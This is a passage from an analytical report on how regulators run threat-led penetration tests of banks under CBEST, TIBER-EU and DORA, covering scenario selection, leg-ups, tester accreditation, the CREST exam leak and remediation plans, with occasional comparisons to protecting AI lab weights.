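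Involving a supplier also means telling more people about the test. The ECB advises the head of the control team to speak to the supplier's senior management early and in confidence. A few of the supplier's staff can then join the control team. The staff who defend the supplier's systems belong to the blue team and aren't told. The tested firm remains accountable for the whole test.

When banks that share a supplier take a pooled test, their authorities choose one bank to lead it, considering the services the supplier provides and the efficiency of the test. Under the Commission's rules, each bank still assesses its own risks, and the lead bank also assesses the risks of involving several firms. Each bank must also complete all the usual steps, from the scope document to the remediation plan, unless the lead authority decides otherwise.

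Pooling therefore saves less work than it might seem to, and it makes secrets harder to keep because every bank has its own control team. The ECB recommends limiting the number of participants and says a pooled test is worthwhile only if the firms rely on common systems. If an important supplier refused to take part, the banks might be able to test only their own side of the connection.

### Attacks that testers cannot carry out

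Testers can't safely or legally carry out every attack a firm might face. The Bank of England says, for example, that physical attacks and distributed denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) may be beyond the scope of a CBEST test. The EU seems more open to physical tests. The Commission expects outside red teams to have skills in physical penetration, and the threat intelligence report must cover ways into the firm's premises where relevant.

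Testers also face limits that would not bind a criminal group or a foreign state. The Commission bans them from destroying equipment without authorisation, making uncontrolled changes to data or systems, and deliberately interrupting critical functions. The ECB wants the contracts to rule out blackmail and threatening or bribing employees as well.

For destructive attacks, the Bank of England allows a compromise in which the testers stop once they are in a position to do damage. In the payments example, the red team would show that it had enough access to disrupt the SWIFT systems but leave them running. The tested bank would learn that an attacker could gain that access, but not how far the disruption would spread or how long recovery would take. The Bank of England accepts that this has less impact than a full test.

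A simulated theft that stops before the data is removed would skip what may be the defenders' last chance to notice. A flag that requires only access to a file would therefore test less than one that requires the red team to get a harmless substitute out of the lab.

If testers can't begin an attack, the Bank of England suggests that the firm explore it outside CBEST. It also asks the testers to raise any omitted scenarios when they present their results. The Commission requires the red and blue teams to hold a joint exercise after the test, and this should cover, where relevant, issues they couldn't test during the attack. They may try some of these on live systems and only discuss others. Discussion can expose a gap in a firm's plans, but it is much weaker evidence of how the firm's staff and systems would respond to the attack.

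## Attack scenarios, and how far testers can imitate a state

A red team in a threat-led test has to base its plan on the threat intelligence provider's research into likely attackers, not just on the attacks it knows best. This is what regulators mean by "intelligence-led". The research makes a test more realistic, but testers still have less time than a state would, and they have to obey the law.

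### From threat to test to repair

In CBEST, the provider writes two reports. One of them, the targeting report, covers the firm as an outside attacker would see it. For each system in scope, the provider lists weak points in people, processes and infrastructure, using information the firm has published on purpose and information it has leaked by accident. The provider looks at the whole organisation because an attacker usually has to get a foothold elsewhere in the firm before reaching an important service.

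The threat intelligence report summarizes the main threats, profiles in detail the attackers the provider scores highest, and describes scenarios in which one of them attacks the firm. The scenarios are fictional, but the provider bases them on real attacks. The Bank of England wants providers to focus on what is probable rather than what is theoretically possible.

The EU expects similar research. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025), the provider should rank attackers by intent and capability, give evidence that each would target the firm being tested, and explain why it left others out. In the ECB's example, a group working for "country X" recently caused a two-week outage at a neighbouring country's payment processor. Country X's government has now told the group to look for a way into European payment institutions, so that it can shut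 them down if tensions rise. That profile gives a bank a specific reason to test its payment systems against the group's methods.

The firm gives providers an overview of the systems in scope, its own assessment of the threats it faces and details of recent attacks. The ECB also wants the firm to tell them about clients who might interest foreign intelligence agencies, and about any unusual research or intellectual property. Testers call this a "grey box" approach, whereas in a "black box" test they start with no inside information. The ECB's reasoning is that an advanced attacker could have obtained the same information with more time and no legal or ethical limits.

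British regulators get at least a week to read both reports before commenting on them at the validation workshop, where the red team also presents its draft plan. The red team must be able to trace each step of the attack to a scenario in the threat intelligence report and to a system in the scope document. This is how the Bank of England preserves its "golden thread". After the test, the firm uses both reports and the red team's findings to write its remediation plan, and the evidence about real attackers helps it make the business case for repairs. A supervisor should then be able to trace a repair to the attack that exposed the weakness, and then to the attacker the red team was imitating.

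### Choosing the scenarios

Under DORA's detailed rules, the provider proposes scenarios that vary in attacker and method and together target every function in scope. The ECB generally expects at least six proposals. The head of the firm's control team then selects at least three, after considering the provider's recommendation, the test managers' comments, the red team's view of what is feasible, and the firm's size and risk profile.

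The European Commission allows at most one of the selected scenarios to depart from the threat intelligence. That scenario, which the ECB calls scenario X, may be based on a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat". A firm that selects only three scenarios must therefore base at least two on attackers for whom the provider has evidence. If nobody has specified a scenario X beforehand, the ECB lets the parties turn an ordinary scenario into one during the attack.

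The scenarios must also include at least one interrupted service, one case of altered data and one breach of confidentiality. A bank could therefore meet the rules with a single scenario about stolen information, but an AI lab whose main worry is the theft of its weights would need more.

The firm's control team selects the scenarios, so the firm has some influence over how hard its test will be. It might prefer to face a criminal group rather than a state. The ECB mentions the attacker's sophistication as something to consider but sets no minimum. The rules limit the firm's influence by requiring scenarios for the attackers with the highest threat scores, and the authority can refuse to approve the report.

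Testers often imitate states. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST Thematic* (2023), a summary of findings from a round of tests, named state actors, organised criminal groups and insiders as the three main types of simulated attacker. The same three were among the most common in the 13 tests that the Bank summarised for 2025. But a red team imitating a state only copies a known group's aims and methods, and doesn't have the group's budget or secrets.

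The evidence requirement also works less well for states than for criminals. A provider can only profile operations that somebody has noticed and linked to a group, so it will know least about the attackers who are best at hiding. And if it concentrates on probable attacks, it may miss the rare and very expensive operations at the top of RAND's scale. Scenario X can partly fill this gap, because the ECB intends it for methods that nobody has seen yet but experts expect. The red team still has to devise those methods from its own knowledge.

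### Insiders and suppliers

A malicious employee or a compromised supplier may already be past the firm's outer defences. The Bank of England values scenarios involving either one because they test the controls inside the network. Its current guide tells providers to research both threats and says that the parties should always analyse and discuss such scenarios, but the Bank does not require every test to include one. The insider or supplier in the scenario can act alone or as part of a sponsored attack, and the sponsor could presumably be a state.

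Scenarios involving an insider need more preparation than others. The red team and the control group have to agree on how much access the insider would have and what they would know about the business. The Bank of England suggests using real user profiles and live devices, and involving staff or suppliers, partly so that the blue team is less likely to notice the simulation. Firms seem willing to do this extra work. In the 2025 tests, the most frequent scenarios involved compromised suppliers, manipulation of staff and malicious insiders, according to the Bank.

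An insider scenario usually begins after the employee has turned against the firm. The firm can learn how much harm that person could do and whether anyone would notice, but not how hard it would be for a state to recruit them, since testers are not supposed to bribe or threaten staff. Even so, this may be the easiest way to imitate a very patient attacker, because a firm can take an afternoon to give its red team a version of the access that the most capable states RAND describes have built up over decades.

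### Limits that the official guides admit

The Bank of England acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare, while test providers have limited time and resources and must respect the law and ethics. The ECB says much the same, and both point out that knowledge of a firm's internal network is often the hardest to gain legitimately. The ECB adds that testers may understand specialised systems less well than attackers who have had time to study them extensively. Some attacks also fall outside the test.

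The EU requires the active attack to last at least 12 weeks, not counting the time the red team spends on its plan and final report. CBEST has no equivalent minimum, only an indicative 14 weeks for its whole testing phase. However, the Bank of England expects firms to consider an extension if the testers haven't fully carried out the scenarios.

The red team may run its scenarios at the same time or one after another. Three scenarios run in sequence over the 12 weeks would get an average of four weeks each. If the blue team catches the testers and the two sides have to work together for a while, that period also counts towards the 12 weeks, so the secret part of the attack can be shorter.

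The European Commission based this minimum on experience with TIBER-EU, to give testers enough time to go through every stage of an attack and reach the flags. That is a reasonable way to set the length of a test, but it has little to do with how long a state would be willing to spend on an attack.

### Leg-ups

When a red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a leg-up, which is information or access that lets it move on to the next stage. The Bank of England also calls this "de-chaining", since the testers skip a link in the chain of attack. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) allows leg-ups when the testers are short of time, when they don't know enough about the business, or when the firm has successfully defended itself.

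Suppose a red team spends the four weeks it planned for getting into a bank's network and fails. The control team could then give the testers an ordinary employee's account. The testers would record that they needed help, then use the remaining weeks of the test to find out how far an intruder with that account could go. Without this leg-up, the bank would learn that its outer defences had held for four weeks, but nothing about the defences behind them.

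The red team's plan lists the leg-ups the team may need, who will grant each one, and by what deadline. The control team and the test managers must both approve any additions, and the testers must report every leg-up they received. The ECB tells firms not to offer leg-ups that provide direct access to a flag or switch off security controls. It also warns the control team not to delay the test unduly. Otherwise, a slow control team could protect a flag by letting the time run out.

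The security company mnemonic argues in *Leg-ups in TIBER testing* that the TIBER guidance often doesn't explain when or how to give testers leg-ups, the help they get from the control team. It recommends giving the smallest leg-up possible and documenting it rigorously. The complaint is only partly fair. The ECB does cover deadlines and responsibilities, but it lets the control team decide what kind of help to give. A larger leg-up takes more of the firm's defences out of the test. An administrator's account might get the testers to the flag sooner than an ordinary employee's, but it would bypass more of the controls that the firm wanted to test.

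Leg-ups are a sensible way to make up for the shortage of time. In effect, the firm concedes that a patient attacker would have got past one stage and tests the next. But leg-ups don't make the testers more skilled at the remaining stages, and a state might be better at those too.

At the CBEST review workshop, the red team also shows how far it got in each scenario and gives its opinion on what else it could have achieved with more time and resources. The Bank of England wants this opinion because real attackers don't face CBEST's limits, and the regulator attends the workshop. The ECB puts the same question on the agenda for the replay exercise, in which the red and blue teams go through the attack together. But the test manager attends that exercise only "if feasible", and the European Commission doesn't require the red team's report to answer the question, so an EU authority could miss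 the answer.

The answer is also more reliable about extra time than about extra resources. Testers who were one step from a flag can say with some confidence that another month would have been enough, but they will find it harder to predict what they would have done with tools they have never had.

### What a captured flag proves

When the Bank of England launched CBEST, the Bank's Andrew Gracie said its results should provide "a direct readout" of a firm's ability to withstand the attacks that, on current intelligence, most threaten financial stability (ITPro, *Bank of England unveils cyber security framework*). The Bank still says CBEST delivers "strong assurance", but neither it nor the ECB treats a test as pass-or-fail.

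If the red team captures a flag without help, the firm has a weakness that a few people could exploit within months while obeying the law. A state could presumably do the same. If the team needed a leg-up, the test shows that an attacker who already had the access the firm gave the team could reach the flag, but not that an outsider could get that access.

When testers fail to capture a flag, the result is harder to interpret. The defences may have held, or the testers may have run out of time, picked the wrong route, lacked a particular skill or stopped at a legal limit.

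An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a state could reach the flag at 80 of 100 firms, and a red team succeeds at half of those 80 and at none of the other 20. The red team fails at 60 firms, and a state could still succeed at 40 of them. A failed attack therefore lowers the chance that a firm is vulnerable only from 80% to 67%, which is weak evidence that the firm is secure. If a better red team succeeds at 72 of the 80, it fails at only 28 firms, of which 8 are vulnerable, so the chance falls to 29%.

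The value of an uncaptured flag as evidence therefore depends on how often the testers succeed where the real attacker would. The official guides give no such rate, and it would be very hard to measure for states, which don't publish their successes. The rate is probably higher for a crime syndicate, whose time and resources are closer to a red team's. The same failed attack could be fairly good evidence that a bank can keep out criminals but poor evidence that it can keep out a foreign intelligence service.

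Leg-ups make a failed attack more informative. If testers start with an employee's account and still can't reach the flag after several weeks, the inner defences have withstood a serious attempt. This result applies only to the routes they tried and to the firm's systems as they were at the time. A commentator in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBESTs "limited point in time assessments", even though they identified 469 successful tactics across 13 tests. The Bank of England doesn't report how many tactics failed or how many flags were captured, so the average of 36 successful tactics per test doesn't show how close the firms came to keeping the testers out.

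An outsider may learn even less about an individual firm. The European Commission requires the attestation to give the length of the active attack and the functions in scope, but it need not list the flags captured or the leg-ups used. An outsider who saw only the attestation would know that the firm had taken a proper test, but not how well it had done.

### Detection and response

One reply to these doubts is that the test covers detection and response as well as the flags. The ECB calls escalation, in which defenders treat the intrusion as a real attack and raise the alarm, "a key part of the test".

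Under the EU rules, the blue team goes through the red team's attack step by step after the test and reports which actions it detected, with the log entries to prove it. In CBEST, the red team's company assesses detection and response using quantitative and qualitative measures, and interviews the defenders after the attack. The tested firm cannot vet the results of this assessment before the regulator receives them.

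This is a good reply, because detection doesn't depend entirely on how the attacker got in. A state that enters through a flaw nobody else knows about still has to find the file it wants and get it out, and the defenders may notice it at either stage. The Bank of England requires CBEST scenarios to assess internal controls and the points where traffic leaves the network, as well as the outer defences. A blue team that spots the red team inside the network and shuts it out has shown a skill that could also help against a stronger intruder.

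How much such a test would help is uncertain because the testers are in a hurry. A red team with four weeks for a scenario has to take risks that an attacker with a year could avoid, and the blue team may catch it because of those risks. A failure to detect the red team is therefore more informative than a success, since a firm that doesn't notice a hurried test team removing data has no reason to expect that it would notice a state doing so. In 2025, the Bank of England found weaknesses in some firms' ability to spot the early stages of an attack and to detect data leaving the network.

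## Who the testers are and how they are vetted

Testers need to be trustworthy as well as skilled, because a red team that reaches its flag has learned how to break into a bank. The European Commission tells control teams to count outsiders' access to sensitive information among the risks of a test. Skill also affects how useful the results are, because a failed attack by a weak team is almost no evidence that the bank's defences work.

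### What "accredited" can mean

People use "accredited" for three kinds of approval. A company can be accredited after an accrediting body examines how it recruits, works and protects data. A person can hold a certificate, usually after passing an exam. An authority can also accept a team for a single test after reviewing its members' experience.

CBEST relies mainly on accredited companies and certified people, while the EU relies on checking each team. A company's accreditation doesn't guarantee the quality of the people it sends, and a certificate shows what someone could do on the day of the exam. Checking each team covers the people who will do the work, but somebody has to repeat the check for every test.

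### CBEST's companies and certificates

A firm taking a CBEST test must hire its threat intelligence provider and its red team from a register on the website of CREST, the industry body. CREST's *CBEST* page describes the scheme as a framework that CREST developed with the Bank of England, and the two still share the vetting. The Bank says in its guide that it does the accreditation itself, but it also calls CREST the accreditation body. To qualify, a company must belong to CREST and meet extra requirements that the regulators have added for finance.

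Companies that want to join CREST have to meet requirements on their operating procedures, the security and development of their staff, their approach to testing, and data security. They apply separately for each discipline, such as ordinary penetration testing or intelligence-led testing. CREST publishes its accreditation standards, and the general one for companies now covers responsible use of AI.

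Members must also follow CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024), which covers competence, clients' interests, ethics and sanctions, among other things. Clients can complain if a company breaks it. Much of the code depends on professional judgement, so companies and their consultants must be able to reasonably justify their decisions, and should ask CREST if in doubt.

The Bank of England also requires accredited companies to employ people with the right certificates. CREST offers three for this purpose:

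- The Certified Threat Intelligence Manager can lead a team that produces threat intelligence.
- The Certified Simulated Attack Manager is competent in penetration testing, project management and controlling the risks to working systems.
- The Certified Simulated Attack Specialist has a lot of experience with the techniques of simulated attacks.

These people sign off all major activities and documents for their company. Less qualified colleagues can presumably work under them, but a firm that suspects its provider of using underqualified staff for important work must tell the regulators.

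The Bank of England says the attack manager and the specialist together ensure "the highest standard of testing". In an earlier edition of its guide, the Bank described the testers' qualification more modestly, as one way to reduce the risk of damage to critical live systems. The two certificates are good evidence that testers can run an attack without crashing a bank's systems, but much weaker evidence that they would succeed where a foreign intelligence service would.

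### The EU's check on each team

The EU has no central register of approved testers. Article 27 of DORA requires testers to be "of the highest suitability and reputability" and to have expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming. They must also provide an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the risks of a test. They must either be certified by an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework, so a company can qualify without being certified.

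"Highest suitability" is hard to check. Article 7 of the European Commission's 2025 regulation adds minimum numbers that a control team can verify from CVs and references.

| Requirement | Threat intelligence provider | Outside red team |
|---|---|---|
| References from earlier work | At least 3 | At least 5 |
| Manager's experience | At least 5 years | At least 5 years |
| Other staff | At least one person with 2 years' experience | At least two people with 2 years' experience each |
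| Earlier assignments by the team, combined | At least 3 | At least 5 |

These minimums keep out beginners, but they measure experience more than skill, and a provider will offer references from satisfied clients. The references have to come from "penetration testing and red team testing", so a team could apparently qualify without ever having done a threat-led test. The Commission leaves the tested firm to make sure its providers can run one. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) offers firms some help, including a list of questions.

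The control team checks each candidate against the legal requirements, records the result and sends the evidence to the test managers before signing a contract. The authority can also block a contract with a candidate who doesn't meet extra requirements under national security law.

Each approach has a drawback. A company must be accredited before any bank can hire it for CBEST work, but if the accreditor makes a mistake, every bank that relies on the register is affected. In the EU, one authority's mistake affects only one test, but the same company may have to prove itself repeatedly, and authorities in two countries could reach different conclusions about it.

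### When nobody qualified is available

The European Commission foresaw that some firms might not find a provider that meets all the criteria. In exceptional circumstances, a firm may hire one that doesn't meet them all, provided the firm takes measures against the added risk and records them. According to a recital, the firm should produce evidence that qualified providers were unavailable. The authority can stop the contract if it isn't convinced.

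A firm might, for example, accept a red team with four references instead of five and ask an experienced outsider to review its plan, with little apparent risk. But the exception covers all the Commission's criteria for providers, including the rules that separate testers from people with a conflict of interest, so a firm could in principle plead a shortage to hire a team that isn't fully independent.

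The exception doesn't let the firm set aside Article 27 of DORA, so the testers still need a good reputation, relevant expertise and insurance. They must still clean up after the test and avoid the destructive acts that the Commission forbids.

### Using the firm's own staff

DORA allows some firms to use their own employees as the red team if the authority approves. The authority must first verify that the firm has enough people and money for the test and has avoided conflicts of interest in designing and running it.

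The European Commission requires an internal team to have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm, or for a technology company in its group, for the previous 12 months. This presumably stops firms from hiring a contractor for a few weeks and calling the test internal. The firm needs a written policy on its testers' competence, training and possible conflicts of interest. It must also make sure that the test doesn't weaken its everyday defences, since the people who know best how to attack a bank may well be people it needs to defend itself.

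The minimum years of experience in Article 7 apply to outside testers. When the authority decides whether to approve internal testers, it only has to "consider" the article's requirements.

Firms that use internal testers must bring in outsiders for every third test. At the normal rate of one test every three years, a firm could go nine years between attacks by an outside team. The Commission counts a mixed team as internal, so a firm can't satisfy the rule by adding one consultant to its own staff. The firm must disclose its use of internal testers at the start of the test, in the red team's report, and in the summary of findings.

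Article 26(8) of DORA is stricter for the significant banks under the ECB's direct supervision, which may use only external testers. CBEST doesn't allow internal teams either.

Internal testers have the advantage of already knowing the firm's network, but they work for the managers whose defences they are testing, and some of their colleagues are on the blue team. Outsiders would therefore have good reason to doubt a report that the testers had failed to get in, even if the testers had done an excellent job. The EU's compromise seems reasonable for a medium-sized insurer that mainly wants to find its weaknesses, but it would be harder to defend for a firm that wanted to use the result to convince somebody else.

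### The tested firm picks and pays

In both systems, the tested firm chooses and pays the testers, so a testing company that hopes to be hired again has a motive to go easy on the firm. Without lying, the testing company could choose cautious attack routes, accept a refusal of help too easily, or describe a captured flag in mild language. A firm that wanted an easy test could also look for a testing company known to be lenient.

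Some other incentives favor finding problems. A red team that never finds anything will struggle to attract clients who want to learn from the test. A head of security who is asking the board for money may prefer a harsh report. Which incentives are stronger probably depends on why the firm is taking the test. A firm may care less about learning from a test if a regulator ordered it.

A tester might also have helped to build or run the defences. The European Commission forbids the threat intelligence provider's assigned staff to do the blue team's work for the tested firm or its suppliers at the same time, or to provide other services that could create a conflict of interest. The rule for outside testers is narrower and bars them only from working for a *threat intelligence provider* that is doing such defensive work. Read literally, it doesn't cover a testing company that provides no threat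 intelligence but helps run the firm's defences, although an authority would presumably object to that company as unsuitable.

Both rules apply to work done "simultaneously", so a company could apparently test a bank one year and sell it the repairs the next. That would give the company a reason to exaggerate problems it knows how to fix.

One company may supply both the intelligence and the red team, as long as it keeps the two groups of staff apart and the intelligence staff don't report to the testers. Otherwise, the company could write scenarios around the attacks its red team already does well.

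CBEST's testers must report a client they suspect of rigging the result. The Bank of England's examples of such rigging include altering the final reports and putting undue pressure on the provider to present a positive outcome. A firm must also report a provider to CREST if the provider tries to manipulate the process or the results.

This duty gives an honest tester some protection. A red team leader under pressure to delete a finding can reply that the rules require them to report the request. But a tester who reports a client will probably lose that client. Testers can also only report what they notice, and they would notice pressure to change a report more easily than they would notice that a system they had never heard of was missing. The regulators' right to see draft reports is a useful second safeguard because it doesn't depend on testers being willing to complain.

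Under the duty, complaints about cheating by banks go to the regulator, while complaints about cheating by testers go first to CREST, an industry body whose members are testing companies. In 2020, CREST had to deal with a case involving one of its members.

### The leaked CREST examination material

In August 2020, CREST learned that someone had put files about its examinations on GitHub and Dropbox. Many carried the branding of NCC Group, a Manchester security company and CREST member. According to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*, one folder was named "cheatsheets", and an account created that July had posted CREST multiple-choice questions and their answers.

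CREST considered the material out of date but changed the examinations as a precaution. It then appointed an investigator with no previous connection to CREST, NCC Group or the security industry. The investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence and found that 25 of about 400 files contained content of concern, according to Muncaster's *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also looked into the matter. Mark Turner, who chaired CREST's British branch and was a director at NCC Group, took no part in the investigation.

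CREST reported a year later that on two occasions between 2012 and 2014, NCC Group employees and candidates had broken CREST's code of conduct and their non-disclosure agreements. One employee had improperly discussed the examinations, and another person had written notes based on them. CREST held NCC Group "vicariously responsible" as their employer. PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage* reports that CREST never established who had posted the files.

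CREST let NCC Group keep its membership because it decided that the breaches didn't reach the threshold for expulsion, but it imposed new security and process requirements on the company. NCC Group (2021) accepted them and pointed out that the investigation had found no evidence that it knew of the breaches or that any of its candidates had gained an unfair advantage. NCC Group's *Governance and standards* still lists CREST among the company's memberships.

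The affair is weak evidence against CBEST. The files concerned CREST's certificates in infrastructure and web application testing and, according to Computing, a more basic examination, but not the manager and specialist certificates that CBEST requires. Nothing in the findings suggests that anyone unqualified worked on a CBEST test.

The episode is more worrying as evidence of how an accreditor polices its members. The breaches went undiscovered for at least six years and were found because a stranger posted the files, not because CREST had checked. The lack of evidence that anyone benefited is only mildly reassuring after so long, because it would be hard to tell a candidate who had seen the questions from one who had studied hard.

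CREST also drew on its own membership for its judges. The investigator gathered the facts, but a panel of NCC Group's industry peers, elected to CREST's executive by its members, examined the report and made the recommendations. Ian Glover, then CREST's president, called the response "entirely proportionate" and told Muncaster that all members pay the same fee, whatever their size, to help avoid conflicts of interest. Equal fees mean that CREST would lose no more fee income by expelling a large company than a small one. But the panel's members could still have a conflict of interest, because they might one day face the same kind of complaint or might be competing with the accused company for work.

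Outsiders had trouble judging the process. CREST released a report with its final statement. But *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (Pwnie Awards, 2021), an entry for a satirical security prize, complained that CREST was keeping the investigation report confidential because of how the investigator had collected the data.

Brian Honan, a security consultant whom Muncaster interviewed, argued that the industry lacks ways to hold individuals, companies and certification bodies to account, whereas other professions can force people to stop practising. The SANS Institute, a training company that issues its own certificates, suggested that reputable outside bodies should accredit and regularly audit the certifiers. The Bank of England does some of this for CBEST. It has reviewed CREST's accreditation processes and codes, and judged for itself that the examinations demonstrate the relevant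 skills. CREST itself made smaller changes. It promised clearer guidance on training and began asking members for declarations about their training material.

### How many testers there are

There are few published figures on the supply of testers. RegTech Analyst's *Prism Infosec joins elite CBEST group to secure UK banks* describes Prism Infosec as one of only 16 companies in the world with CBEST accreditation. The Bank of England's latest summary of results covered 13 tests, so on those numbers Britain has more accredited companies than a round of tests needs.

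The count of companies may be misleading, though. It doesn't separate intelligence providers from red teams, and the companies can also work on STAR-FS tests, on tests in the EU and for clients outside finance. A bank may have to rule out a company that already helps to defend it. Certified people also have to sign off the work, so a company with only one available attack manager can't do much more work by having more junior testers.

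The earlier edition of the Bank's guide put the average CBEST test at 6 to 7 months, compared with 9 to 12 now. The Bank doesn't say how much of the increase comes from waiting for providers.

A rough calculation suggests that the EU needs few testers. Suppose 100 firms each need an outside red team every three years, which makes about 33 tests a year. Each test involves at least 12 weeks of attack, plus planning and up to four weeks for the report, so one team could probably complete no more than three a year. The EU would then need 11 teams, or 33 people at the legal minimum of three testers per team. Real teams may be larger, and clients won't book them one after another, but even three times as many testers would be only about 100 people.

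Finding people with the right experience is harder. New companies can build their references through ordinary penetration tests, so the EU's minimums don't exclude them completely. CREST (2024) has moved some of its examinations to more than 1,000 test centres in 74 countries, with invigilators in the room. That should make it easier to enter the profession, but the examinations CREST names are not the ones CBEST requires for attack managers and specialists. A newcomer also still needs five years of experience to lead a red team under the EU rules. A new testing regime for AI labs would probably have to compete with banks for experienced testers.

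## What happens to the findings, and how repairs are checked

A threat-led test gives a firm a list of weaknesses, but the firm becomes safer only when it repairs them. For example, a red team attacking a bank might find an administrator's password in a file that every employee can open, and use it to take control of a payment system. Over the following months, the testers write up the finding, the bank's defenders comment on it, and managers decide what to do. The regulator follows most of this process but probably never learns which file held the password.

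### Weaknesses that cannot wait

Most repairs wait for the testers' report, but a real attacker could find the same weakness in the meantime. If the red team discovers a critical weakness during the attack, the ECB lets the control team start repairing it immediately. The control team must consult the test manager closely and disrupt the test and its secrecy as little as possible. If the testers come across a real intruder, the head of the control team can suspend the test.

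In CBEST, a firm can also make an early repair if the threat intelligence provider finds a major weakness, but the Bank of England wants the firm to tell the regulator about it. The regulator has to act on urgent notifications that are relevant to its work, but the Bank doesn't say how, or whether it would warn other banks with the same problem.

### The draft report and the review workshop

CBEST testers generally have to deliver a draft report within two weeks of finishing the test. It includes separate summaries for the firm's board and technology leaders, an account of how far the testers got in each scenario, and detailed findings with recommendations. Their assessment of the firm's ability to detect and respond to attacks is also due within two weeks.

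The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024), written for the lighter British scheme, has testers rate each finding on two scales. Impact runs from very low to critical, and "speed of impact", which is mostly about how easily an attacker could exploit the finding, runs from very low to very high. Testers also record whether the firm closed the finding during the test. The password would probably get the top rating on both scales, because the testers used it to take full control of an important system without help or sophisticated methods.

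The Bank puts less weight on likelihood, the more usual measure, because it assumes disruptions will occur. This is sensible because nobody has good data on how often states attack banks. But the speed rating can mislead. A finding gets the lowest rating if exploiting it would take a lot of time, resources and inside knowledge, and a determined state may have all three.

After a CBEST, the regulator arranges a review workshop with the control group and both providers. They check that the testers covered the agreed scope, go through the findings and discuss possible repairs. If the control group thinks the draft report contains mistakes, it can raise them with the regulator before or during the workshop, and the testers can correct them in the final report.

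This protects the firm from errors, but it also gives the firm a chance to argue for softening a finding. The regulator's presence should make that harder, because supervisors can ask the testers directly whether they agree.

### What the regulator does not see

A firm removes some details from a CBEST report before the regulator sees it, including staff names, network addresses, server names and the commands the testers typed. The regulator might therefore read that poor password storage let the testers take over a payment system, but not where the password was stored.

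In the EU, the authority has more choice over what it receives. The European Commission requires the control team to give the test managers the red team's and blue team's reports, and to leave out sensitive information if the test managers ask. Sensitive information includes intellectual property, confidential business data, and anything attackers could readily use against the firm's systems.

The firm also writes a summary for its senior managers and the authorities. The Dutch central bank's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Format* (2026) makes the head of the control team responsible for delivering it. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025), the summary should leave out technical detail about weaknesses, which is "highly sensitive and for the entity only".

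The ECB worries that attackers could obtain these details. A regulator that kept every full report would hold a list of ways into the country's largest banks, some of them still usable, and would itself become an attractive target. AI labs would have at least as much reason as banks to object to a regulator keeping such reports.

But redaction weakens oversight. A supervisor can judge whether a bank seems to have understood a problem and set a reasonable deadline, but can't compare the repair with the original technical evidence. If two banks have configured the same system badly, the supervisor may not notice that their findings match. And because the firm does the redacting in CBEST, it could remove something embarrassing and call it a technical detail. The Bank of England forbids unnecessary redaction, but it is hard to tell from a redacted report whether the firm followed that rule.

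The regulator does have other sources. In CBEST, it usually gets weekly updates during the attack, questions the testers at the workshop, and receives two assessments that the firm can't vet. EU test managers can compare the firm's summary with the two teams' reports before approving it. A foreign authority that only observed the test doesn't automatically get those reports, so it depends more on the firm's account.

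An earlier version of the EU framework, which survives in an unofficial copy called *Closure phase*, let the lead authority review the more detailed findings if it thought this necessary. That seems a reasonable compromise, because the authority can read the findings without keeping a copy.

### The EU's timetable

The European Commission sets deadlines for most of the steps between the attack and the remediation plan. If a bank's active testing ended on 1 March 2027, the latest dates would be these:

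| Date in 2027 | Weeks after testing ends | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | Active testing ends, and the control team then tells the blue team about the test |
| 29 March | 4 | The red team's report is due |
| 10 May | 10 | The blue team's report, the replay and the joint exercise are due |
| 24 May | 12 | The authority accepts both reports (an assumed date) |
| 19 July | 20 | The summary and the remediation plan are due |

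The authority "accepts" the reports by confirming that they contain the required information. The Commission sets no deadline for this. If the authority took until 28 June, the bank would have until 23 August to submit its plan.

According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025), every later step builds on the red team's report. If the red team takes its full four weeks, the blue team has six weeks left to write its own report and take part in both exercises. The blue team has to list what it detected, assess the testers' recommendations, and give its own explanation of why the successful attacks worked. For example, the testers might blame the password finding on careless file permissions, while the defenders might know that staff kept the file because the approved password store was too slow.

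After the replay, the red and blue teams hold a joint exercise called "purple teaming". They look at other attacks the testers might have tried and how the defenders might have responded. The ECB also suggests discussing the planned repairs with the red team, who can say whether a repair would have stopped them.

The ECB prefers testers to wait until both exercises are over before cleaning up. This presumably preserves the evidence, but it could leave some of the testers' software on a bank's systems for up to ten weeks. A bank therefore has a good reason to hold the exercises early.

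CBEST does not require an equivalent joint exercise. The Bank of England requires only a debriefing with the firm, the regulators and the providers.

By 19 July, the bank in the example would have had the written finding about the password for 16 weeks without the timetable requiring it to repair anything. A sensible bank would change the password as soon as the test allowed. But some repairs, such as reorganising which employees can reach which systems, can take much longer, and the Commission lets the bank propose the dates.

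### What a remediation plan contains

Article 13 of the European Commission's 2025 regulation requires the plan to cover the following for each finding:

- a description of the shortcoming
- the proposed repairs, their priority and when the firm expects to complete them, including any improvements to how it identifies threats, protects its systems, or detects and responds to attacks
- an analysis of the root cause
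- the staff or departments responsible for the repairs
- the risks of not making the repairs and, where relevant, the risks of making them

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Remediation Plan Guidance* (2025) adds that one person at management level should own the whole plan, and that each finding should have its own owner and a closing date based on how critical it is. The ECB also wants firms to repair more than the system the testers attacked. If the testers got in through a system that lacked a security update, the firm should install the update and, where needed, improve how it updates all its systems. In the password example, the bank would need to delete the file, find out why staff had stored a password there, and check whether they had done the same elsewhere.

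The ECB lets a firm postpone repairing a flaw if it is willing to accept the risk, or if the repair would cost far more than it is worth, as long as the firm justifies the decision. This is reasonable for minor flaws. For serious ones, it gives a lot of weight to the firm's own tolerance for risk, even though regulators test large banks because much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. The supervisor can at least challenge the firm's reasoning, since the plan has to state the risks of doing nothing.

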